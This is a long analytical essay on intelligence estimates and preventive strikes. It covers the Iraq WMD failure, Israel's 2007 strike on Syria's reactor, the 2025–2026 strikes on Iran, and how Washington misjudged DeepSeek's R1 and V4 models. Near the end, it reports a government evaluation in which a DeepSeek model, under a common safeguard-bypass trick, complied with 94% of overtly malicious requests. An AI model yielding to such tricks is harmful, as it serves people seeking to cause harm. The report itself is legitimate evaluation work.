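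In Britain, Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found that analysts who had underestimated Iraq in 1990 risked turning worst-case estimates into the accepted view. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that neither Britain's analysts nor its policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any banned weapons or programmes. It also reported that one British source had described nerve agent in glass containers, which experts thought improbable, and that someone had noticed that the description resembled the film *The Rock*.

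The inquiries had more difficulty assessing political pressure. The Senate committee found no evidence that it had caused the exaggerations, and its chairman, Pat Roberts, pointed out that America's allies and the UN had held the same beliefs. He called the error "a global intelligence failure" (quoted in *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004)). Three Democrats on the committee disagreed in their own statement, arguing that officials had made clear which answer they wanted. The Robb–Silberman commission found no distortion from political pressure either, but conceded that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. Its mandate did not allow it to study how policymakers used the intelligence.

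The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, wrote that the pressure on analysts in 2002 "appears to have been unusually intense". In *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005), it reasonably objected that the commission had recommended pushing analysts harder without first finding out whether the White House had pushed them too hard. Pressure need not involve an order to change a sentence, and analysts may have given way to it without knowing it. But pressure from the White House cannot explain why French and German intelligence also suspected Iraq, since their governments opposed the war.

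Leaders misused the intelligence most clearly when they presented it to the public. Butler wrote that the British government's September 2002 dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them. Chilcot said the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". A second Senate report, which most of the committee's Republicans opposed, found in 2008 that American leaders' statements about Iraq's nuclear programme generally matched the estimates but left out the disagreements among the agencies.

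The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the case for the CIA, accepted in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts had worked badly, but he thought better work would have made them less certain without leading them to the truth. Saddam had built such weapons before, used chemical weapons against Iran and his own people, lied to inspectors, and continued to act as if he had something to hide. It seemed absurd that he would have disarmed in secret and then endured sanctions for years. According to Jervis, analysts relied on this sense of plausibility far more than they realized, and mistook it for evidence from the tubes and the informants.

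Jervis was probably right about October 2002, but his defence is much weaker for the following March, when the inspectors had visited hundreds of sites. It is also unclear how much an honest statement of doubt would have mattered. An estimate of 60% instead of near-certainty could change a government's decision only if its strike threshold lay between the two. After Iraq, the agencies reformed how they express doubt, and in 2007 the memory of the failure made Bush unwilling to bomb a suspected reactor in Syria.

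### A rational mistake?

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that a government that made none of these errors could still have attacked by mistake. In their model, a weaker state decides whether to invest in weapons that will take time to arrive, and a stronger state decides whether to attack before they do. If the stronger state can see the investment, its threat of attack deters the weaker state from investing, and there is no war. If the investment may stay hidden, the weaker state is tempted to arm in secret. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

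A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the weaker state loses 10 by running a secret programme, gains 100 if the programme succeeds, and loses 100 if it is attacked. The stronger state discovers a programme 40% of the time and then always attacks. It is harder for the stronger state to decide what to do when it has discovered nothing.

If it never attacked in that situation, the weaker state could expect to gain 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 10 by arming. It would therefore arm, and the stronger state would regret having waited. If the stronger state always attacked, a programme could never succeed. The weaker state would not bother to arm, and the attack would be pointless. The only stable outcome is that each side is unpredictable. When d is the chance of discovering a programme, the stronger state attacks without having discovered anything with probability

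1 − 10/(100 − 200d).

This comes to 50% when d is 40%, and to 83% when d is 20%. Once d reaches 45%, arming is no longer worthwhile and the danger of war disappears, so detection can prevent war even when it is far from perfect.

The model also predicts how many of these attacks would be mistakes. The stronger state is indifferent between waiting and attacking only when the probability it assigns to a hidden programme exactly equals its strike threshold. If that threshold is 20%, four out of five attacks made without discovering a programme would hit a state that was not arming.

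*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), part of a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, applies the theory to 2003. The attacks of September 2001 left American leaders less sure that they would detect a danger in time and more afraid of what a hostile state might do with a nuclear weapon. Iraq also looked easy to defeat. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but it could have devastated its neighbours with conventional weapons, so a war there would have been far more destructive.

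David Lake, another political scientist, replied that this leaves out too much. He questioned whether there had been any uncertainty, since everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing weapons. He also pointed out that the administration had grossly underestimated the cost of the war because it failed to consider what would follow Saddam's fall. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials had not been certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out, and that a rational government might have attacked even without the misperceptions Lake described.

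Lake has the stronger argument about cost. White House officials spoke of $50 billion to $60 billion, but the United States spent more than $800 billion. About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. In the formula for the strike threshold, C was many times larger than the government believed, so the attack might not have been justified even if the government had been right about Iraq's weapons.

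The model also fits Iraq in early 2002 better than Iraq in March 2003. By then, inspectors were in the country, and if they had stayed, Iraq would have found it much harder to restart a weapons programme in secret. According to the model, that should have made war less likely. Debs and Monteiro could reply that nobody knew how long Saddam would let the inspectors stay. Their argument applies more naturally to AI, because rivals have no inspectors in each other's data centres.

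### Would the war have come anyway?

Some scholars think the weapons were never the real reason for the war. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, argues that the United States wanted to restore its reputation for strength after September 2001, and that defeating Iraq was a way to do so. If so, a better estimate of Iraq's weapons would not have changed the decision to invade.

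The order of events gives this some support. *Deliberating Preventive War* recounts that Bush spent much of 2002 building support for overthrowing Saddam. In July, according to the minutes of a Downing Street meeting, the head of British intelligence returned from Washington with the impression that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Vice President Cheney declared in August that there was no doubt about the weapons, before the agencies had begun to write the NIE. Few people studied the NIE once it was ready. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary before the Senate voted for war by 77 to 23.

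The NIE itself was therefore probably not decisive. The belief that Iraq had weapons mattered more, because it was much older and the whole case for war rested on it. Karl Rove, Bush's political adviser, wrote in his memoir that he doubted there would have been a war without that belief. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had told Parliament that the aim was to disarm Iraq, and he would have found it very hard to win its vote for any other purpose. If the agencies had reported in 2002 that they did not know whether Iraq had any weapons, Bush might still have wanted to invade, but would have had to persuade Congress and his allies with the evidence that the inspectors were about to collect.

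## Strikes on Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025

In 2007, four years after invading Iraq, President Bush declined to bomb a secret reactor in Syria, and Israel bombed it instead. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, although American analysts believed Iran was not building a weapon. The United States joined the attack about a week later.

### A building near the Euphrates

American intelligence agencies had known since about 2001 that North Korean nuclear officials were working with senior Syrians, but not what they were working on. In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building in a canyon near the Euphrates, at a place they called Al Kibar. Unnamed officials later explained the search to reporters in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials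 on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

Analysts could not tell from the satellite pictures what the building was for. The Syrians had covered the main hall with thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid its resemblance to North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts could see no large cooling system, ventilation or electricity supply. In the spring of 2007, they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building. The officials would not say where these came from, but later press accounts credit the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

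Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls in the photographs to those in satellite pictures to make sure both showed the same building. The interior photographs showed a steel-lined reactor vessel under construction, with tubes for fuel and control rods arranged much like those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Only North Korea had built that type of reactor in the previous 35 years. No power lines left the site, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research, so the reactor's most likely purpose was to make plutonium.

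The agencies gave Bush four judgments, each with its own confidence level:

| Judgment | Confidence before the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was meant to supply a weapons programme | Low |

To make a bomb, Syria would also have needed uranium fuel, a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and a weapon design. The agencies had found none of these. They still believed the reactor was for weapons, because they could think of no other reason to take on the expense and political risk. They had low confidence in this belief only because it rested mostly on reasoning.

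### Why Bush declined and Israel struck

In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalls that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the building. Bush replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say it was a weapons programme. They had told him they believed it was, but with low confidence. After Iraq, Bush apparently judged the evidence by whether he could defend it in public, rather than by whether it made the danger probable.

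President Bush also had an option that his administration preferred, which was to combine diplomacy with a threat of force to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. Vice President Cheney argued for an American strike, but by his own account nobody else at the meeting agreed.

Olmert's government saw a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to Israel's existence. By early August, the pipes and pump house that would bring cooling water from the Euphrates looked complete. American officials thought the reactor could start at any moment, though weeks or months of testing were more likely. Bombing a running reactor could have contaminated the river, so Israel was running out of time. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel. The Americans said Israel had neither sought nor received their approval.

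Both governments then kept quiet so that Syria would not feel forced to retaliate. Syria denied that it had a reactor and did not retaliate. When the American government made the story public in April 2008, it sounded surer than its analysts were. The White House said in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that it had "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, although the analysts still had low confidence on that point.

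### What inspectors found in Syria

Syria blew up the ruins that October, buried them and put a new building on top. It let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008 and then stopped cooperating. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor but could not determine the purpose of three other suspected locations, as the IAEA (2012) restated a year later.

Much of the missing evidence appeared in 2026, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad. In July the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material, and inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). The agency also identified the plant that had made the fuel. It linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities"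 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

So Syria did have fuel for the reactor and had apparently planned to extract plutonium, as the American analysts had inferred. In *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calls the reactor's design very efficient for producing bomb material, but adds that "intentions cannot be judged". No Syrian weapon design has come to light. The analysts' belief was probably correct, and they were right to warn Bush how little direct evidence they had for it.

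### Capability, intention and time

Analysts knew much more about Iran's equipment. Iran had declared its main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, and inspectors visited them. The dispute was about what Iran meant to do with the uranium.

In December 2007, three months after the raid on Syria, American intelligence agencies published a judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. At the Syria briefing, an intelligence official said he regretted the wording. He explained that a weapons programme has three main parts (bomb material, a missile to carry the bomb, and the design of the warhead) and that Iran had stopped only the design work.

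A state's capability is what it could build with its materials, equipment and skills, while its intention is what its leaders have decided to do. The time to a bomb is how long the remaining work would take once its leaders decided to build one, so a short time is no evidence that they have made that decision.

In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, gave senators the American assessment that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised a return to the programme he had suspended in 2003 (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. By the IAEA's count, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% by the time of the attack. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%,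 which is a short step from 60%. With further enrichment, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs.

Estimates of how long Iran would need to get a bomb varied partly because they measured different things. Slattery, Landay and Banco, reporting for Reuters, write that American agencies expected Iran to need three to six months to produce the material and build a bomb. Lillis and Cohen, in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*, give an American estimate of up to three years for a weapon that Iran could also deliver to a target of its choice. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, thought Iran could have a usable weapon sooner than the civilian agencies estimated. All these estimates counted from the point when Iran decided to build a bomb.

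### Israel's case for attacking Iran

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, announcing the attack on 13 June 2025, said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons. He said Iran could have a weapon within a year, or even within a few months (Israel Hayom, 2025).

Israel had shown American officials evidence of Iranian research on neutrons, on plastic explosives, and on a system for setting off several charges at once, which a nuclear bomb needs. The Americans replied that this showed only research, some of it repeating work from before 2003, according to *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025). Israeli intelligence also believed that Iranian scientists had formed a secret "Special Progress Group" about six years earlier. The group's alleged aim, according to The Economist's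 *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*, was to make building a weapon much quicker if Khamenei ever ordered one.

The two countries' analysts disagreed less than their leaders' statements suggested. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that Israeli officials also accepted that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. Israel based the timing of the strikes on the state of Iran's air defences rather than on new intelligence. It had destroyed much of them in October 2024, and by March 2025 senior Israeli officials had decided to strike by June, because they expected Iran to have rebuilt them by the second half of the year.

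One Israeli official asked what would happen if Iran rushed for a bomb and Israel could not tell. "There is no safety zone left", he said. This was the best argument for striking, because it did not depend on any Iranian decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Khamenei had a 10% chance of ordering a bomb in the coming year. If building it took two years and outsiders had a 95% chance of noticing in time, the risk of a surprise bomb would be 0.5%. If building it took three months and they had only a 60% chance of noticing in time, the risk would be 4%. A government that would strike once the risk passed 2% would wait in the first case and attack in the second, even though it thought Khamenei equally likely to order a bomb in both.

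### Why allies with the same evidence decided differently

The Syrian case shows the effect of the strike threshold most clearly. The United States and Israel had exchanged intelligence on Al Kibar, and both were convinced that it was a reactor. But a Syrian bomb could have destroyed much of Israel, while the United States was far away and could retaliate with a huge arsenal. Israel therefore expected a much greater loss from waiting, so its threshold was lower. Bush was also fighting in Iraq, and another war based on disputed intelligence would have been very damaging for him.

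In 2025 Israel again had more to lose than the United States, and Iran's weakness had temporarily made attacking it less dangerous. President Trump was still negotiating with Iran when Israel struck. On 21 June he ordered strikes with American bombers and cruise missiles on Fordow, Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. There is no published evidence that American analysts had changed their minds about Khamenei in the meantime.

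But Israel had already started the war and absorbed the first retaliation, so an American strike now had less added downside. Israel's attack also made waiting look more dangerous. Brett McGurk, a former American official, warned that if the war ended with Fordow intact, Iran might be more inclined to build a weapon. Fordow lay deep under a mountain, and only the United States had bombs thought capable of reaching it. Both changes lowered the American threshold for a strike too.

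The threshold does not explain everything, because Trump also rated the danger higher than his analysts did. Asked about Gabbard's testimony, he said "I don't care what she said" and added that Iran had been very close to a bomb. His CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared Iran to a football team that had gone 99 yards down the field and would surely try to score. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, thought the real division was between spies and politicians within each country. His view fits the reporting on 2025 better than the idea of a dispute between American and Israeli intelligence.

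### How far the strikes set Iran back

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Within days, an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency leaked to the press. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reports that the agency estimated the setback at "a few months" and that the White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". The CIA soon said it had evidence of severe damage, according to Defense One (2026).

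These claims conflict less than they seem to. Slattery and colleagues report that American agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the war. This delay of about six months was longer than the leaked assessment suggested, but still short. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but probably not the uranium they had already enriched. Iran could therefore have lost most of its nuclear industry and still be a year or less from one bomb.

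The delay could also be longer than estimated. Israel had killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector, thinks their deaths have made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei on the first day. Trump said that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) quotes Gabbard's written testimony of 18 March, which said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability, a point she left out when she spoke. The next day she told the House Intelligence Committee that before the war Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).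 Both statements may be true, since a state can plan to rebuild without having started, but only the second supported the president's case.

After two months of this second war, Iran was still estimated to need nine months to a year to build a bomb. The new attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

### What the attackers no longer know

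Before June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA believes that about half of its uranium enriched to 60% was in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency has been unable to check since the bombing. In March 2026, Ratcliffe told senators that Iran had exactly as much of this uranium as before, which he took as a sign of success, but no inspector had verified the amount.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but never went, because Israel began bombing that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

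The attackers probably lost intelligence sources too. Much of the Mossad's knowledge had come from agents inside Natanz and Fordow, and the strikes put both sites out of action. American judgments about Iran's intentions had long centred on whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon, and after he died, analysts had to work out who would make that decision. Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence research, said after the first strikes that Israel did not know where the uranium or the centrifuges were. He argued that an agreement would at least have left fewer unknowns.

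A strike can also reveal evidence about its target. When the Syrians demolished Al Kibar after the strike, they exposed concrete structures inside it that confirmed what the photographs had shown. But the bombing did not uncover the reactor's fuel, which inspectors reached only 19 years later. An attacker who destroyed a data centre might find it harder to locate a trained AI model, because engineers can copy a model to another site far more easily than they can move tonnes of uranium.

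In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency had inspected only one site in Iran since the June 2025 war, the Bushehr power station. By then the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

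## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that seemed about as good as the best OpenAI then offered. A week later American chip shares crashed, and senior officials in Washington said R1 had surprised them. Unlike Iraq and Syria, which had hidden their weapons programmes, DeepSeek had described its methods in public papers and let anyone download the model.

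### The release and the crash

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 and released the full version in December. R1 was also open-weight, so outsiders could download its trained parameters, run it and test it. According to The Japan Times (2025), DeepSeek said its reasoning models equalled or beat the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost.

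On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, whose chips train most advanced AI, fell 17%, wiping out $589 billion in market value. The Edge Singapore reports that this was the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion. Other chipmakers' shares fell by double-digit percentages, as Nusca (2025) wrote in Fortune the next morning. Investors feared that if a leading model needed so few chips, AI companies would buy fewer of them.

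Washington worried more about China's progress. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and DeepSeek said it had trained its models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, called R1's release "AI's Sputnik moment".

### What $5.6 million paid for

Much of the shock came from the reported cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in late December, put that cost at $5.576 million. Many people took this as the price of catching up with OpenAI and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

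DeepSeek had multiplied the hours its chips spent on V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It published the equivalent figures for R1 only in September 2025, in a revised version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that appeared in Nature.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
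| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and test runs. The total also omits salaries, the company's previous models and the trials it ran on a smaller model before R1. DeepSeek did not rent its chips. A commentator in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* says that it had run its own data centre since about 2019, so it had to pay for its hardware in advance. The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what it would cost to train V3 again for someone who already knew the method and could rent the chips. The $294,000 figure for R1 is even easier to misread, because it covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1.

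Some technology executives doubted that DeepSeek had used only the chips it named, according to Oxford Analytica. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million. Outsiders can confirm the model's size because they have its parameters, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text. The formulas also cannot show what other chips the company owned or how it used them.

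### How DeepSeek saved computing power

V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, or word fragment, that it processes, whereas an ordinary language model uses all of them. Most of V3's 671 billion parameters are divided among many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router picks 8 out of 256 experts, and one shared expert always runs. Only 37 billion parameters, about one in eighteen, are active at a time, so the model can store a great deal of knowledge without the computation needed to use every parameter at each step.

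DeepSeek also reduced V3's memory use and the time lost to communication between chips. A language model stores data about the text it has already read, and V3 compresses this data. It does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take half the space. Engineers arranged the work so that the chips could exchange data while they were still calculating, which mattered because the H800's main weakness was its slow links to other chips. Sebastian Elbaum, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*, thinks the shortage of good hardware probably drove some of these improvements. If so, the American restrictions helped make DeepSeek more efficient, and that efficiency then made the restrictions look ineffective.

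Meta reported using about 30.8 million chip-hours to train its biggest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, which was eleven times as many as V3 used. An analyst who knew that DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s, and assumed that it was as efficient as Meta, would have expected it to take about 21 months to train a model of V3's quality, but it took two. DeepSeek's greater algorithmic efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power) would have undermined that estimate, much as unknown uranium in the Urals undermined forecasts of the first Soviet bomb.

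R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. In mathematics a simple program could check the result, and in coding it could run the answer against tests, so DeepSeek did not need people to write out model solutions for this stage. It then compared each answer's reward with the average for its group:

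advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. The rarer right answers are, the more strongly training reinforces each one. Older methods needed a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer was going. Comparing answers within a group made that second model unnecessary.

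This training raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added some written examples and further rounds of training for R1.

### Did American intelligence miss it?

The case for an intelligence failure rests mainly on what officials said afterwards. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". It infers that the agencies had not warned them what DeepSeek had achieved or what it might mean. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, said in a 2025 Hoover Institution podcast that R1 had surprised the CIA, and she called the episode a near miss.

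Neither of them cites an intelligence document. The Cipher Brief concedes that most of what the agencies knew is classified, and mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Policymakers can be surprised by something their analysts have written about, as the senators who skipped most of the 2002 estimate on Iraq could have been. Historians can read the CIA's forecast for the Soviet bomb, issued five days before the test. Until somebody publishes a comparable estimate of DeepSeek, nobody can say whether the agencies missed it, or saw it and failed to get policymakers' attention.

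People who followed the research were much less surprised. Zegart recalls a meeting a few weeks after the release at which none of Stanford's AI faculty found R1 unexpected, because they had been watching DeepSeek for a couple of years. The company had tested V3's two main design ideas in V2, which came out in May 2024. ChinaTalk's commentator read the V3 report and wrote about the firm just after New Year. The report said that DeepSeek had used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning, so an attentive reader knew in December that R1 existed. The $5.6 million figure was in the same report, but it helped to wipe $589 billion off Nvidia's market value only a month later, when the public noticed DeepSeek.

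The Cipher Brief lists further clues, including subsidies for computing power in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, and Chinese press profiles from 2023 that described the company's pursuit of AGI. These clues are easier to pick out in hindsight. Many Chinese companies had ambitious plans and local subsidies, and most did not produce a model like R1. The papers were a better indicator because they contained results that other researchers could check.

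There is also a good argument that R1 was not much of a leap. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made it that January in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out most of a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it somewhat weaker, which he counted as another factor of two. A training cost of about an eighth of theirs would therefore be on trend. He put the training cost of Anthropic's comparable model at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million.

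Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the chip restrictions, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* also finds that V3 follows the usual relationship between size, data and computing power. A former OpenAI employee told ChinaTalk that R1 had mostly not surprised him, because he knew how o1 worked. He had spent months arguing with people who were sure that o1 relied on something more elaborate than reinforcement learning. Outsiders had overestimated how hard OpenAI's method would be to reproduce, so they thought its lead was safer than it was.

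OpenAI had given the government a fairly modest estimate of its lead. Its employee Katrina Mulligan told The Washington Times (2025) that the company had informed senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. R1 came out just over four months after the preview of o1 and about six weeks after the full version, so the estimate was close to right measured from the preview but a few months too long measured from the full version. Officials who took it seriously should have expected a rival to o1 in the first half of 2025, though not necessarily from China or at such a low price.

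The evidence suggests that R1 surprised people who had not followed the research, but it does not prove an intelligence failure. Being surprised by R1 was also a less serious error than failing to detect a weapon, because R1 gave China no decisive advantage and the United States lost nothing by learning of it on the day of its release. A developer with a dangerous system would have more reason to keep it secret, in which case following published research would not help.

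### From alarm to dismissal

Some early reactions were clearly exaggerated. FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, said in its headline that R1 "reportedly surpasses" leading American models, although its text attributed a more modest comparison to DeepSeek. Others suspected theft. The Cipher Brief reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said DeepSeek might have used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included them in the last phase of V3's main training.

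By June, The Japan Times reported "a growing conviction in Washington" that DeepSeek's capabilities might have been exaggerated and had relied heavily on American technology. A senior official also accused the company of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Investors had changed their minds too, and Nvidia was soon worth more than before the crash.

In September the government published its first full test of DeepSeek's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model won on almost every benchmark. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the same announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

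The scores, which CAISI republished in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | Anthropic's Opus 4 (May 2025) | OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 72.6 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 58.3 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
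| Repairing real software | 25.4 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Hacking exercises | 16.7 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, but was far behind GPT-5 at hacking, the skill on this list with the most obvious military use. "Trailing far behind" therefore fit the hacking scores but not the science scores. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

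CAISI could not settle whether people had overestimated R1 in January, because it compared R1 with models released months later and did not test o1. R1 scored 72.6% on the science questions in CAISI's evaluation, close to the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported. On the software test, DeepSeek had reported 49.2%, almost twice CAISI's figure. The set-up may explain part of that difference, since CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. But DeepSeek had warned in its paper that R1 could not use tools and had improved little on V3 at software engineering. The people who thought R1 had overtaken the United States had also missed this warning.

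The evaluation also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. CAISI found that one American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at 35% lower cost on average, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini did not exist in January, and the comparison covers the price of using a model rather than training one, so it does not contradict the $5.6 million figure.

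Washington as a whole swung from underestimating DeepSeek to overestimating it, then partly corrected itself, although there is little evidence that the same individuals made both mistakes. The missile gap followed a similar pattern, but correcting it took four years and a new kind of satellite. CAISI needed only eight months because it could download R1 and test it. It has since measured DeepSeek's lag more directly, and in spring 2026 put V4 about eight months behind the best American models.

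The scare influenced views on policy even among people who did not exaggerate R1's importance. Zegart thought that much of the press coverage was wrong and that R1 was not a major engineering milestone, but she said it had changed her mind about AI policy. She had leaned towards pausing and protecting the technology, and now wanted the United States to race faster.

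## DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 in 2026: developers' claims against outside tests

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4. The most capable version, V4 Pro, is open-weight like R1, so CAISI could run it, and it published its results on 1 May. Even so, estimates of V4's capability lag (the time between the release of a leading model and that of an equally capable rival) ranged from two to eight months.

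The lowest estimate of V4's lag comes from the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish. According to CAISI, they make V4 look about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), saying that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of three to six months.

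### How CAISI measured the lag

CAISI adapted a method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. The AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

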